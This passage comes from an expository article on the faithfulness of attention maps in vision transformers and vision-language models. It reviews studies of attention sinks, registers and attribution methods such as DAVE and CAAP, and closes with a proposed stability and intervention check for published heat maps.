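The shift keeps the content only roughly the same, since it also changes the position embeddings and the edge of the crop. Kumar and Jain faced the same problem when they compared patches of a full image with the same patches in a crop, but they used a control that the shift test lacks. They based their claims on the contrast between patches near an object and patches far from it, and checked this contrast at identical grid positions.

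Ro and colleagues didn't check whether the prediction stayed the same. For images where it changed, a different attention map is to be expected. The prediction probably stayed the same for most images, since small shifts changed only 9% to 16% of predictions in tests of other standard transformers. But those models weren't CLIP, and most of the shifts were smaller than a patch. The model's confidence can also change while the top label stays the same, for example if its confidence in "dog" falls from 90% to 55%.

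The maps clearly differ in where the outliers are. How much they differ overall depends on the outliers' share of the attention, which is unknown for these CLIP models.

The premise about reasons is the weakest. *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (Kurek, Trejter and colleagues, 2025) lists a similar idea among the usual assumptions behind faithfulness: on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. But a photo often contains more evidence than the model needs. The ear and the muzzle might each be enough to identify the dog, and a small change to the photo could affect which has more influence.

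The same information could also reach the CLS token from a different token in each crop. The model might store a summary of the image in the token for a patch of sky on the left in one crop and on the right in the other. Both attention maps would correctly show which token the CLS token attended to, but a reader would be wrong to think that the sky's pixels mattered.

The argument from instability works best against the most common reading of an attention heat map, that bright spots mark the pixels that led to the prediction. If a small shift of the image moves the brightest spot from one patch of sky to another and the model still predicts "dog", the pixels in both patches were probably unimportant. The argument doesn't show that the map is wrong about where the attention went.

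### The debate over language models

Researchers had a similar dispute about language models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that attention weights often had little correlation with gradient-based measures of how much each word mattered. They also replaced the attention weights in trained models, either by shuffling them or by searching for the most different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. Very different weights often gave nearly the same prediction, so they concluded that standard attention doesn't provide meaningful explanations.

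Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the search had too much freedom. It chose new weights separately for each text, whereas a real model computes its weights with components trained together with the rest of the network. The movie reviews in one data set averaged 179 tokens, so there are many ways to combine them into a single positive or negative verdict. They also argued that attention can be one explanation without being the only one.

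For a fairer test, Wiegreffe and Pinter successfully trained complete models to copy the original's predictions while attending to different words. On the movie reviews, one such model scored 0.906 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, about the same as the original.

But the new attention weights, which came from a model trained to attend very differently, seemed less meaningful. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested them in a simple network that processes each word separately and uses the weights to combine the results. On the movie reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with the new weights. This suggests that the original weights contained useful information about which words mattered. On one of the four data sets, though, the new weights worked just as well as the original ones.

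Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones. They accept that alternative weights should worry anyone who wants a single faithful account of a prediction.

Both papers base their conclusions mainly on LSTMs, networks that read text one word at a time, so the conclusions don't transfer directly to vision transformers. In the shift experiment, the unmodified CLIP model produced both attention maps, so the objection about too much freedom doesn't apply. But the experiment compares two slightly different images, whereas Jain and Wallace compared different attention weights for the same text.

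### Clean maps in models with registers

An attention map may still not be a faithful explanation after registers remove the bright spots on background patches. In *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, Lappe and Giese (2025) tested what they call the patch integration assumption, which is that the image's final vector is a weighted average of patch features and that the attention map shows the weights.

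In a model with registers, the attention output for the CLS token has two parts:

$$o = \sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i v_i + \sum_{j \in \text{registers}} a_j v_j$$

Here a is an attention weight and v is a value vector. The map shows only the weights in the patch part.

Lappe and Giese ran four sizes of DINOv2 with registers on everyday photos. In the last layer, most of the attention went to patches in the Small and Base models, while more went to registers in the Large and giant models. In the giant model, the split varied widely between images, and some had almost no attention on their patches.

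Attention to registers might not matter if their value vectors were short or repeated what the patches already contained. Lappe and Giese therefore computed the output again using only the patches, and then using only the registers. They compared each version with the full output using centered kernel alignment (CKA):

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(XX^{\top}YY^{\top})}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(XX^{\top}XX^{\top})\,\mathrm{tr}(YY^{\top}YY^{\top})}}$$

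X and Y each contain one vector per image from one of the two versions, with the average vector subtracted, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. XXᵀ contains the similarity between every pair of images, so CKA is one if both versions arrange the images in the same way and near zero if the arrangements are unrelated.

The patch-only output matched the full output almost perfectly in the Small and Base models, but the match was much worse in the larger models. In the giant model, the register-only output was closer to the full output than the patch-only output was. A classifier trained on the full output also did poorly on the patch-only output of the Large and giant models.

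In one example from the giant model, the attention map looked much cleaner than the map from the version without registers. But the patch-only output had a cosine similarity of −0.0092 to the full output, so the two were nearly at right angles. If both were measured right after attention, where the full output is the sum of the patch and register parts, the registers must have canceled everything the patches added in the direction of the patch-only output. Lappe and Giese note that the mismatch wasn't this extreme for every image.

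Removing the registers doesn't fully solve the problem, because each layer adds its output to the CLS token's existing vector. In the giant DINOv2 without registers, that vector was much longer than what the patches added to it in the last layer, and it was already very similar to the final vector. The last-layer map therefore shows where a small correction to the vector came from.

The larger models do use the image. Registers and the CLS token can only get information about it from patches in earlier layers. A last-layer attention map doesn't show this transfer because much of the relevant information has already moved out of the patches.

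The Base DINOv2's outliers jumped in the shift test, but Lappe and Giese found that its patch features matched its image vector well. The two results are compatible because the shift test used layer 11 and Lappe and Giese used layer 12. A jump in one layer therefore isn't enough to dismiss a map from another.

### Removing attention sinks from vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about images by feeding image tokens and text into a language model. Unlike CLIP's CLS maps, their attention maps usually show how much the question's words attend to each image token. But they make the argument from instability cleaner, because researchers can change the map while keeping the image and question fixed.

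In October 2026, Zhang, Martin and colleagues did this with ten models in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*. They used V\*, a set of questions about small objects in large images, where a box marks the object in question. They counted an image token as a visual sink if it lay outside this box and got at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly over the image.

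Language models usually also have a text sink, often the very first token. Zhang and colleagues found that a visual sink's key points in nearly the same direction as the text sink's key. To remove a visual sink, they changed only this part of its key:

$$k_j \leftarrow k_j - \left(\langle k_j, \hat u\rangle - \mathrm{median}_i\,\langle k_i, \hat u\rangle\right)\hat u$$

Here û is the direction of the text sink's key, and the median is over all image tokens. After the edit, the sink's key extends no further along û than a typical image token's key. The sink's value vector stays the same, so the token keeps its content but no longer draws unusually high attention.

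The table shows four models with clear sinks and ordinary attention, followed by an exception:

| Model | Largest share of image attention on one token | Brightest token is on the object | Same answer as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25% → 4% | 0% → 47% | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 24% → 5% | 0% → 41% | 98% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 34% → 5% | 0% → 72% | 94% |
| Pixtral-12B | 57% → 2% | 0% → 16% | 97% |
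| Gemma-4-12B | 15% → 13% | 1% → 0% | 85% |

In the first four models, the attention maps changed completely, but accuracy changed by at most three percentage points. Before the edit, the models answered between half and three quarters of the questions correctly, although the brightest token was never on the object. Reading those maps as showing where a model found its answer would therefore have been wrong every time.

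This is because the sinks had short value vectors. In the layer where they were strongest, they received 29% to 77% of the attention on the image but contributed only 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output.

The object became the brightest spot without getting more attention, because the attention that the visual sinks had held went back to the text sink. When Zhang and colleagues forced the freed attention onto the image instead, attention to the object rose by up to 2.6 times, but accuracy didn't improve. So a bright spot in the right place doesn't show that more attention there would help.

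Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that editing a model's attention creates a different model. That objection is weaker here, because Zhang and colleagues applied the same rule to every image and didn't search for weights that preserved the answer.

Sinks can affect a model's answers, as they do in Gemma-4. Most of its layers can attend only to nearby tokens, so the question tokens can't attend to the text sink, and image tokens act as sinks instead. These image sinks have value vectors of normal length and supply most of the attention output in their layers. Editing them changed 15% of the 12B model's answers, although the attention map hardly changed.

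The sinks also show that attention can be stable without faithfully explaining the model's answer. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the question with a generic prompt, the set of sinks stayed almost the same. Because such sinks change so little from one question to the next, we can learn little from them about how the model answers a particular question.

### What attention maps can still show

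CLIP's attention maps are steadiest in the semantic heads, once the outliers are excluded. It is therefore reasonable to show one of these heads with the outliers hidden, as long as the caption gives the share of attention that was hidden. Choosing a semantic head isn't enough, because the outliers jump as far in these heads as in the others.

A more stable attention map still needs a separate test of faithfulness. The giant DINOv2 with registers produces maps without outlier patches, but these maps don't show how the model forms its image vector.

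Cleaned maps contain useful information about where to look in an image, whether or not their weights explain the model's answer. Zhang and colleagues used them to choose a region to enlarge when a model became uncertain during its reasoning. For Qwen3-VL-8B on V\*, the region missed the object in 78% of cases with the original map and 10% with the cleaned one. Across the seven models on which they compared the two maps, enlarging the region raised accuracy by an average of 4.1 percentage points with the cleaned map and 2.9 with the original.

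Attention maps can also describe how information moves through a model. Xia's (2026) *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* uses them to study how fine-tuning for a specific task changes CLIP. Across 80 training runs on satellite images and pet photos, Xia measured how the entropy of the CLS token's attention changed. Models whose attention stayed more spread out also kept more of their original ability to classify other images, with correlations of 0.61 for the satellite runs and 0.90 for the pet runs.

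Xia treats this as a description and doesn't claim that broad attention causes better performance. Jumping outliers are also less of a problem for this kind of measurement, because entropy depends on the sizes of the weights, not their positions in the image. It stays the same if a bright spot moves from one patch of sky to another.

### DAVE and the input gradient

Other methods directly estimate how parts of the image contribute to the output. Many use the input gradient, which measures how a tiny change in each pixel would change the model's score for a category.

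Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, split this gradient into two parts. They write each layer of a vision transformer as a matrix that multiplies the input, where the matrix itself depends on the input. In an attention block, for instance, the attention weights form part of the matrix. Leaving out constant terms, the product rule gives

$$F(X) = L(X)\,X, \qquad \text{derivative of } F = L(X) + (\text{derivative of } L)\,X.$$

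The term L(X) is what the layer did to this input, which Wróbel and colleagues call the effective transformation. The other term measures how the layer's behavior would change if the input changed slightly. They drop this second term because it can be very large and unstable.

A one-number example shows how the gradient differs from the effective transformation. If L(x) = x, then F(x) = x², and an input of 3 gives an output of 9. The gradient is 6, so multiplying it by the input gives 18, twice the output. The effective transformation is 3, so multiplying it by the input gives 9.

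DAVE then repeats the calculation on 50 versions of the image with a little noise and small spatial changes, such as rotations and shifts. It realigns the results with the original image, averages them, and multiplies the average by the pixel values to get the map.

On DeiT3, the highest point of DAVE's map was on the right object 65.8% of the time, compared with 53.8% for the next best method. When Wróbel and colleagues removed pixels in order, starting with those rated least important, the model's confidence in its answer also stayed high longest with DAVE's ranking. On another measure of localization, DAVE came third for the original vision transformer.

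DAVE's maps are stable partly by design, because each one averages the maps from 50 versions. If a bright spot landed on a different patch in each version, each patch would keep only a fiftieth of the brightness, and the spots would barely show in the final map. A stable DAVE map therefore doesn't show that the model's attention was stable. The method also treats the attention weights in each version as given, so it leaves out how the pixels determined those weights, which is an important omission for a study of why attention jumps.

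### CAAP and activation patching

An intervention can test more directly whether a patch matters. The simplest is to cover the patch and see whether the prediction changes, but this can miss important patches. If a dog's ear and muzzle are each enough to identify it, covering only one of them barely changes the prediction.

*Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called CAAP, which runs the model on the real image and on a blank white one and stores the internal vectors from both runs. For each patch, it then inserts the real image's vectors for that patch and its eight neighbors into the first two thirds of the layers in the blank image's run, and reads the resulting score for the category. A high score means that the vectors from this small area can produce the answer almost by themselves.

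To compare methods, Izadi and colleagues deleted the highest-rated pixels first and recorded how the model's score fell. They also started from a blurred image and revealed the highest-rated pixels first. The table shows the average score while revealing minus the average score while deleting, in percentage points, so higher is better:

| Model | Attention rollout | Best other method | CAAP |
|---|---|---|---|
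| ViT-Large | −11.6 | 22.8 | 30.8 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 4.8 | 31.0 | 41.5 |
| DINOv2 Large | 10.9 | 28.5 | 37.0 |
| DeiT3 Large | −5.5 | 35.8 | 33.3 |

CAAP did best on three of the four models. Rollout, which uses attention weights alone, did poorly on all of them. This is some of the most direct evidence that attention is a poor guide to which pixels matter, although the comparison didn't include plain last-layer maps.

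CAAP tests one small area at a time, so it can miss patches that matter only in combination. The vectors it inserts also already contain information from the rest of the image, so an outlier on a patch of sky could carry information about the dog, and inserting it into the blank run might give the sky a high score. In CLIP-L/14, sinks are already strong in layers 11 to 13, and CAAP inserts vectors up to layer 16. Izadi and colleagues found good localization for CLIP, so this can't happen too often, but nobody seems to have checked whether CAAP's maps jump after a one-patch shift.

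### Faithful ViT

Hu and colleagues (2024) tried to make the explanations more robust with a method called Faithful ViT. It adds random noise to the image, removes the noise with a diffusion model (a network trained to restore noisy images), and runs an ordinary vision transformer on the result. It averages over several noisy copies to produce the final map.

Their definition of a faithful model has two conditions. If an image changes by no more than a set amount R, the k most attended patches must overlap by at least a fraction β, and the prediction must change by no more than γ. Both conditions concern only stability, so a model that attended to the same k patches in every image and always answered "dog" would satisfy them, even if its attention map had no bearing on its answer.

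Kurek and colleagues reproduced the method in 2025 and made the same criticism of the definition. Their results broadly agreed with the original ones. In these tests, an attacker changed each pixel by up to 8 out of 255 brightness levels to disrupt the model and its maps, and the added denoising made both more robust. The method used far more energy than the alternatives. Kurek and colleagues also found a counterexample to one of the published theorems and judged the proof of another insufficient.

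Faithful ViT's definition doesn't fit the shift problem well. A one-patch shift can turn a black pixel white at a sharp edge, a much larger change than 8 brightness levels. The method might still help in the shift test, but its definition gives no reason to expect that. The resulting map would also describe the denoiser and transformer together, which can behave differently from the transformer alone.

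### A check for anyone who shows an attention map

A few extra runs are enough to show whether a heat map is stable. For CLIP-B/16, one can resize the image to 256 by 256 pixels (16 by 16 patches) and take all nine crops of 14 by 14 patches, which share the central 12 by 12 patches. After aligning the maps, one can count how often each shared patch is among the five brightest. A patch that is bright in all nine crops is a much safer basis for a claim than one that is bright in two.

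Recording the predictions is also important. Comparing all the category probabilities is better than comparing only the top answer because it also reveals changes in confidence. If the prediction changes along with the map, the map may reflect a real difference in how the model processed the two crops.

Researchers should report the spread for each head before averaging, for example as the median and range of the EMD between every pair of crops. They should also report the share of attention on outliers, registers and the CLS token itself, because a stable map of the patches means little if most of the attention goes elsewhere.

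Finally, the map needs a comparison with an intervention. One can replace the pixels of the brightest patch with a blurred version and measure how much the prediction changes. Separately, one can leave the pixels alone and block the CLS token's attention to that patch in the last layer. Doing the same to several dimmer patches shows how large a change to expect from any patch. The combination of results suggests how to read the bright spot:

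| Blurring the pixels | Blocking the attention | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the prediction | Changes the prediction | The patch matters, and the model uses its token in the last layer |
| Changes the prediction | Little effect | The patch matters, but its information reaches the output another way |
| Little effect | Changes the prediction | The token holds information from elsewhere or serves as a sink that the model needs |
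| Little effect | Little effect | The patch doesn't matter, or other patches provide the same evidence |

Repeating the test on several bright patches at once can separate the two possibilities in the last row. If the prediction still doesn't change, the caption should say only that the map shows where the model attended.
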